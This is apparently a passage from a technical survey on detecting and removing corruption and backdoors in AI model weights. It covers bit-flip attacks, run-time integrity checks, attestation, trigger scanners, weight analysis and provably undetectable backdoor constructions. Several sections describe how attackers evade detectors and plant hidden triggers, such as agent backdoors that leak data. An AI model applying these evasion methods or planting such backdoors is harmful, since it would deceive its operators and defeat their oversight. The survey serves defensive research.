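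### Run-time checks

An operator can protect a running model by hashing its weights in memory at regular intervals and comparing the result with the signed manifest. This detects any change in the stored weights, but each check has to read all of them.

Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, test the model's computation instead. They give the model a fixed text, let it generate one token, and check whether the values in its last layer before token selection match stored ones. They treat any difference as a sign of corruption. They can run this test every few minutes, or after every answer but before the user receives it.

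The researchers injected 500,000 random single-bit flips into each of ten model versions with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the ten versions when the test runs after every answer of up to 200 tokens.

| Length of the fixed text | Single flips detected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8.1% to 47.6% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 40 tokens | 81.0% to 99.6% | 0.6% to 1.5% |
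| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

Detection rates near 99% for most models therefore require the longest text, and add more overhead than the 1% to 7.7% that the paper's abstract gives for 200 tokens. The missed flips did not noticeably change the models' perplexity, and most were in the lowest bits of a weight. The test also caught every tested version of PrisonBreak and of a similar attack.

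Tahmasivand and colleagues did not test backdoors. An altered unit that outputs exactly 0 on the fixed text would not affect the last layer's output, so an attacker who knows the text could try to design such a unit. Most current language models use smoother activation functions that rarely output exactly 0, which makes this harder. Keeping the text secret would also make it harder. The comparison requires the same rounding every time, so the operator would probably have to record new reference values after changing the card or the software.

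The system can also repair weights without reloading the model. It stores what each layer computes from known inputs, treating the bits of each weight as a whole number so that no rounding occurs. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 4, 5 and 6, and the stored sum is 4 + 10 + 18 = 32. If the system finds that the third weight is damaged, it can recover the value as (32 − 4 − 10) / 3 = 6. It can restore up to 50 parameters per layer, and the stored data take up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory.

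### Checks inside the chip

A periodic test leaves time for an attack between checks. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a circuit that checks weights every time the chip reads them from memory. Unlike error-correcting code, the circuit uses a secret key stored on the chip, and an attacker can't calculate valid check values without it.

When quantising a model to INT4, the developer hides a 36-bit check in the lowest bits of every 512 weights and adjusts later weights to compensate for the small errors this causes. Every 8 kilobytes of weights also has a separate 16-byte tag. The chip can start computing once the first hidden checks succeed, but it doesn't release the results until it has verified the full tag. The checks depend on each block's position as well as its contents, so they also reject a valid block that an attacker has moved. This should help against page-table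 attacks that make a model read the wrong block.

In simulation, reading all the weights of a model with half a billion parameters took 0.41% longer than without protection. A comparable design with separate tags for each block took 1.95% longer. The hidden checks raised perplexity by less than 0.4% on average. The circuit and its memory would take up a quarter as much area as the small test accelerator, and the team did not manufacture a chip. The design also doesn't cover physical attacks or a malicious model that its owner has authorised.

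### Protecting only the sensitive weights

An operator can save space by protecting only the weights whose corruption does the most damage. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on INT8 models that control robots. Without protection, three chosen bit flips reduced one model's success rate on simulated tasks from about 90% to 0%. The team then barred the attacker from one early layer, which held 3.1% of the weights, and had it search again for the most damaging flips elsewhere. The model still succeeded in 80% of trials after three flips and in 60% after 100. When the team instead protected a random 3% of the weights, the success rate fell to 10% after three flips.

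Each figure comes from 30 trials and assumes that the protection never fails. The sensitive layer is also hard to guess. In a related model, protecting only the final part that outputs the robot's movements did not raise the number of flips an attacker needed. In a third model with a different design, protecting 14% of the part that generates movements failed because the attacker found other useful weights. An operator would have to repeat the search for each architecture, and a new attack might find weights that the search missed.

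An INT8 model with 7 billion parameters has 7 gigabytes of weights. Gao and colleagues calculate that one check byte for every eight bytes of weights would add about 0.9 gigabytes. The table compares this with the other methods.

| Protection for 7 gigabytes of INT8 weights | Extra storage | Can it repair weights? |
|---|---|---|
| One SHA-256 hash of everything | 32 bytes | No |
| LM-Fix, detection only | Under 1 kilobyte | No |
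| SILK, one 16-byte tag per 16 kilobytes | About 7 megabytes | No |
| One check byte per eight bytes, 3.1% of weights | About 27 megabytes | Yes, a few flips |
| One check byte per eight bytes, 5.3% of weights | About 46 megabytes | Yes, a few flips |
| LM-Fix with recovery data | About 130 to 350 megabytes | Yes, up to 50 parameters per layer |
| One check byte per eight bytes, all weights | About 0.9 gigabytes | Yes, a few flips |

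Saving storage is therefore a weak reason for protecting only some parameters if the operator just needs to detect a change and can reload the model from an intact file. It is a stronger reason on a robot or other small device that has to repair errors immediately.

Methods that check only weights do not protect the temporary data a language model keeps while it answers. Many servers compute the internal values for a common opening text once and reuse them for every request that starts with it. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, used software to flip single bits in these shared values. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, the flips mostly led to fluent but altered answers, and the error affected later requests for as long as the server kept the values. A checksum at the start of each batch caught any single flip with negligible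 overhead. SILK also covers this temporary data.

### Models on someone else's machine

A customer who uses a model over the internet can't hash its weights or run a test inside the server. Baser and colleagues propose that the server commit to the model's intermediate values for each answer. The customer then selects layers and checks short proofs that their values fit the published model. For LLaMA 2, this added 0.97% to the server's time, and the customer's check took 0.12% of the time needed for the answer. The chance of catching a false computation depends on which layers the customer selects. The method doesn't check whether the published model itself was sound.

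Confidential computing uses hardware to protect the model from the people who run the server. The processor encrypts a program's memory and prevents other software, including the operating system, from reading it. In a procedure called attestation, the processor also hashes the program when it starts and signs the hash with a key tied to the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one before sending any data.

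Attestation can confirm which parameters the server loaded only if the hash covers the model as well as the program that runs it. Schulz and colleagues point out that InferONNX, a 2025 system that runs ONNX models in protected memory, assumes the incoming file is authentic. A backdoored file would also run there, and the protection would hide it from the operator. The program should therefore check a signed manifest before it loads the model.

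Physical access weakens these guarantees. In the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks of 2025, researchers placed a circuit between a server's processor and its memory modules, recorded the encrypted traffic and extracted attestation keys. Someone with such a key can sign a false report for a machine that runs different software or weights. Attestation is still useful against remote intruders and other customers on the same machine, but a customer who distrusts the server's owner also needs some assurance about who has physical access to it.

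## Detecting corruption without a trusted copy

An inspector often has no trusted copy to compare with, only the suspect model and perhaps a record of its training. This can happen when a company downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger, or when a developer suspects that someone altered a checkpoint before anyone hashed it.

### Crude damage and small edits

Banerjee and Aarne claim that zeroed weights and random noise are easy to see. This is convincing for sabotage that starts partway through training, but not for damage to the initial weights, because there is no earlier loss curve to compare with.

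A backdoor doesn't have to raise the validation loss, because usually no validation example contains the trigger. Even if one example in a million did, and the backdoor raised the loss on that example from 2 to 12, the average loss would rise by only 0.00001, which nobody would notice. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoored models scored less than 1% below the originals on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability.

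Even random noise can go unnoticed if it is small enough. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, added noise to the early layers of small language models, changing the weights about as much as ordinary fine-tuning would. The noise was roughly 0.1% of the size of the weights, and accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places. The traces that Banerjee and Aarne describe therefore depend on the size of the change, and an attacker who wants a backdoor can keep that change small.

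### Testing behaviour

In a black-box test, the inspector gives the model many prompts and looks for bad answers. This works for corruption that is always active, such as a political slant, but to find a backdoor the inspector has to guess the trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible triggers of two tokens and 125 trillion of three. Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box tests unlikely to find either backdoors or secret loyalties. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, people can already train open-weight models to have simple secret loyalties that evade such tests.

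The inspector's chances are somewhat better than these numbers imply, because backdoors often respond to more than the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the trigger also produced harmful answers. The backdoors in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* made a model leak private data through its tools. With a one-word trigger, they activated by accident on 0.8% to 1.2% of ordinary requests, or 40 to 60 times in 5,000. With a trigger of four or five words, the rate was 0.1%, or about five times in 5,000. An inspector who logged every tool call might notice even five leaks, but five subtle bugs in generated code would be much harder to spot.

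### Reconstructing the trigger

Another approach is to search for the trigger itself. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise some of their training examples, including poisoned ones. It has the model generate text, collects fragments that recur, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and attention.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner did less well on six models with a backdoor that inserts insecure code, where the output varies. It found a working trigger in most of them.

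The scanner's first step can fail if the trigger is not a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that step on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. *Lethe* (2025) describes other triggers that are hard to reconstruct, such as a topic, a sentence structure, a writing style, or several words that must appear in different parts of the prompt.

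An attacker who edits weights by hand has a further advantage, because the model never trains on poisoned text and so cannot memorise it. The scanner's ranking step might still identify the trigger, but the inspector would have to get candidate triggers from another source.

### Reading the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. The method requires a trusted copy of the base model and a few clean models fine-tuned from it, but not a clean version of the suspect model.

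It relies on the idea that a model trained to react to a certain token must have changed the weights that process this token. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean model, and let x(k) be the vector that this layer receives for token k. The score

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to the token. Some tokens have high scores in every model fine-tuned from the same base, so Khilar compares each score with the same token's scores among the clean models:

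z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) is the average of those scores and s(k) is their standard deviation. Suppose "the" scores 5 and "ledger" scores 2. If "the" averages 4.8 among the clean models with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is only 0.4. If "ledger" averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 6, which makes it the suspicious one.

Khilar tested this on backdoors that made small language models agree with a user's wrong answer. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. But attackers who knew about the method could get around it.

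| What the attacker did | Triggers recovered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14 of 14 | About 100% |
| Left the first 6 layers unchanged | 12 of 14 | About 100% |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged, then added noise to them | 0 of 8 | 100% |
| Trained the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 8 | 100% |

The last attack did not reduce accuracy. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each of those models, but other tokens scored higher in other parts. Reporting several candidates would have found the trigger, though Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

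Khilar also used the highest z to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all. At first this flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the comparison models. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a standard size, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model.

All of these models had about half a billion parameters or fewer, and weight analysis seems to get harder as models grow. Khilar cites another detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Weight analysis would also miss any part of a backdoor built into the chip.

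### Watching activations and features

Other detectors monitor a model while it answers and raise an alarm when an input produces unusual internal values. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several of them on language models, using AUROC to measure how well each separated triggered inputs (rather than whole models) from clean ones. All had an AUROC above 0.94 for a simple, well-learned trigger, but those that use only internal values did worse on a trigger that depended on context.

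*SpecGuard* (2026) uses a technique that many servers already run to save time. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. If the large model suddenly starts to reject most proposals, a backdoor may have changed its behaviour. The paper describes how this can go wrong:

- The draft model may have the same backdoor, in which case the two models agree on the malicious answer. This could happen if both came from the same compromised developer.
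- Some clean requests also have a low acceptance rate, especially those with short answers, and these cause most of the false alarms.
- A trigger that doesn't activate the backdoor on a given request goes undetected, though this was rare in the tests.

The false-alarm rate matters a lot for such monitors because they check every request. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets its threshold from 50 clean prompts, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would get about 50,000 false alarms daily. These monitors also can't show that a model is free of backdoors before deployment, because they detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger.

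Interpretability research tries to explain what a model's internal values represent. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values down into many separate features, most of them inactive at any time. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

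Khilar found a similar gap. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the examined weights were restored to their original values. So an inspector who finds a trace of a backdoor may not have found the part that makes it work. *LLM Forensics* also compared prompts with and without a known trigger. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison and would have to guess which features are suspicious.

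### Comparing checkpoints

An inspector who has a series of checkpoints can measure how much the weights changed between them. If an attacker swapped in a separately trained model, the change would be obvious, because independently trained networks have very different weights even when they give similar answers. A fine-tuned copy of the real model would cause a much smaller change.

Detection also depends on how often the developer saves checkpoints. In Ersoy and colleagues' attack, the attacker trained a backdoor privately for 500 steps and added a tenth of the resulting change to the shared model every 25 steps. If each training step moves the weights a distance of 1 in a random direction, the 500 private steps move them roughly √500, or 22, so each addition moves them roughly 2.2.

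- With a checkpoint every 25 steps, honest training moves the weights by √25 = 5 between checkpoints. With the addition, they move by √(5² + 2.2²), or about 5.5.
- With a checkpoint at every step, the distance is normally 1, but about 2.4 at a step with an addition.

The inspector would probably miss an increase from 5 to 5.5 but notice one from 1 to 2.4. Real training steps don't point in random directions, so the true figures would differ. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping a snapshot of every step but expect storage to be a serious bottleneck. Logging only the distance at each step would take almost no storage, but the log is useful only if the attacker can't falsify it. Neither record helps if the attacker corrupted the weights before the first checkpoint.

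### How much an alarm proves

Most models are probably clean, so even a good detector may raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one model in 1,000 is corrupt, and a detector flags 95% of corrupt models and 2% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models:

- 100 are corrupt, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and the detector flags 1,998 of them.

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged models, or about 4.5%, are corrupt. The test is still useful because only about one in 19,600 of the models it passes is corrupt, and the inspector can concentrate on 2,093 models instead of 100,000. If a second test with the same error rates also flags a model, the probability that it is corrupt rises to 69%. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which may not be true. For example, both could flag a clean model because it was trained with an unusual learning rate.

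The result also depends on how common corruption is. If one model in ten were corrupt, 84% of flagged models would be corrupt. Nobody knows the true share, but corruption is probably more common among models that a hostile state has reason to attack than among random downloads.

If one in 1,000 models is corrupt, the false-alarm rate must be below 0.095% for a flagged model to be more likely corrupt than clean. To establish this with 95% confidence, researchers would need to test about 3,150 clean models without a false alarm. The published tests are far smaller. No false alarms on 13 clean models is consistent with a true rate of up to 21%, and none on Khilar's six is consistent with up to 39%.

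Methods that return a candidate trigger are less prone to this problem because the inspector can test the candidate. If the model misbehaves whenever the candidate is in the prompt, the alarm was correct.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient inspection can detect, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They gave one construction that works against inspectors who can only query the model, and another that works against inspectors who can also see the weights.

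The first uses digital signatures. The attacker treats each input as a message m followed by a few less important details z. In a loan application, m could be the applicant's data and z the last digits of the requested amount. The backdoored model is

h′(m, z) = the attacker's answer, if z is a valid signature of m,
h′(m, z) = h(m, z), otherwise,

where h is the original model. To get a loan approved, the attacker computes a signature of m with a private key and puts it in place of z. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which h and h′ differ, so any number of test queries will give the same results for both. Someone who sees several signed applications still can't sign a new one.

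This works for any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. But an inspector who can see the weights may notice the part of the network that checks signatures, because the construction doesn't hide it.

The second construction hides the backdoor from inspectors who see all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a kind of network with a fixed random first layer. The model computes

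h(x) = sign( Σ w<sub>i</sub> cos(2π(g<sub>i</sub>·x + b<sub>i</sub>)) ),

where the g<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are random and the w<sub>i</sub> come from training. The attacker draws the random values in a special way, so that adding a secret vector to x shifts every cosine by about half a period and reverses its sign. Suppose there are two cosines, with values 0.5 and −0.2 and weights 1 and 2. The sum is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the model answers "yes". Adding the secret vector changes the sum to −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, and the answer becomes "no".

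The special random values look like ordinary ones. Telling them apart would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems used in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The attacker runs the correct training program on the correct data and tampers only with the random number generator. But anyone who sees the same input with and without the secret vector can subtract one from the other to recover the vector, then use the backdoor on any input.

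Later papers extended these results in several directions.

| Construction | What the inspector can see | Networks covered | What undetectability assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, 2022 | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features, 2022 | Everything | One hidden layer with random weights | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU networks, 2022 | Everything | One hidden layer with random weights | Finding sparse patterns in noisy data is hard |
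| Obfuscated networks, 2024 | Everything | Networks and language models with obfuscated parts | Secure obfuscation of programs is possible |
| Compressing first layer, 2026 | Everything, with unlimited computing power | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | No unproven assumption |

The last row covers *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). Its backdoored models have almost exactly the same probability distribution as honest ones, so even unlimited computing power hardly helps the inspector. But this is a different kind of backdoor, which lets the attacker change any input a great deal while the output stays almost the same. This could be useful against a system that compares faces, but it doesn't let the attacker choose an arbitrary answer. The paper does rely on cryptographic assumptions to prove that nobody else can find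 such pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a flaw in the 2022 result for random Fourier features. Without knowing the secret, anyone can efficiently find changes to the input that fool the model more effectively than the backdoor does, so the backdoor gives the attacker no real advantage, even though it is undetectable.

### What the theorems leave open

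These theorems prove only that some backdoors can't be found, and they have little bearing on language models trained in the usual way. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which precisely defines a normal model. The weights of a trained model have no known distribution, and a change in one layer also affects all later layers. The paper extends a similar technique to trained image classifiers, which narrows the gap between the theory and trained models.

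The 2024 paper *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* covers language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, even the honest models in that paper must contain scrambled programs. Ordinary models don't contain them, so a scrambled part would itself be suspicious.

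In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that attackers can't use poisoned labels to plant a backdoor whose triggers are too hard for anyone to learn to recognise. If a training program can learn the rule for recognising them from a set of labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. The defender still has to obtain the examples, which is difficult if nobody has yet seen the backdoor triggered.

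Kaneko's proof does not cover rules that an attacker writes directly into the weights, and the paper cites a 2024 construction that does this. An attacker who replaces parameters can therefore plant a trigger that defenders can't learn to recognise even after seeing many examples, which poisoning doesn't allow.

A customer can also prevent some of these attacks without detecting them. The random-feature backdoor depends on special random values, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers or have several independent servers generate them together. This works when the customer specifies the training program and only rents the computers, but is much harder when the supplier also designs the training.

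### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender could remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing hands, which people do without checking for germs first because it removes any that are there and does no harm otherwise.

The method works out the correct output for an input from the model's outputs on other, random inputs. Suppose the correct output for a number x is 3x, and a backdoored model returns 0 instead of 30 when x is 10. The defender splits 10 at random into two numbers, such as 4 and 6, and queries the model on those instead. The model returns 12 and 18, which add up to 30. If the model is wrong on 5% of inputs, both outputs are correct at least 90% of the time, so the defender can repeat this with other random splits and take the most common sum. The attacker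 can't prepare for the queries because they are random.

This protects even against undetectable backdoors, and the defender doesn't need to see the weights. But it works only if the correct answers have a known simple structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for tasks close to linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees. Nobody knows of such a structure for recognising faces or answering questions in English. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models. The defender also has to run the model several times for each answer.

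Randomised smoothing needs less structure. The defender adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers, so a small change to the input can't have a large effect. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proved that this neutralises backdoors that rely on input changes much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use larger changes, and adding more noise lowers accuracy. The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a chosen one, so that averaging over them doesn't help.

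Researchers have tried to remove backdoors from language models by further training. *BackFlush* (2026) tested this on four types of trigger, which worked 95% to 99% of the time before treatment. One version of the method reduced the success rate to between 1% and 4% but raised perplexity from about 6 to between 10 and 14, a serious loss of quality. Another reduced it to below 1% and left perplexity at about 6. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) takes a related approach, based on the idea that different backdoors share internal mechanisms.

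Ordinary fine-tuning is much less reliable. In Khilar's experiments, one pass through clean data left attack success at 99%, and the persistence theorem shows that gradient descent can't remove some backdoors. If the defender knows part of the trigger, a simple filter may be enough. Deleting the recovered token from every prompt lowered attack success from 100% to 5% on average across six models. Editing the weights to ignore that token lowered it to 10%.

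A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't test whether removal worked. These success rates come from experiments in which the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they could test the trigger afterwards. The defender of a real model would have to trust that a method that worked on those backdoors also removes an unknown one, even if the attacker knew about the method and prepared for it.

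Banerjee and Aarne therefore also recommend planning for a model in use that may still be corrupt. An operator can run it in an isolated environment, give it only narrow tasks and monitor what it does. They also suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work, which helps as long as the same attacker hasn't corrupted all the models.
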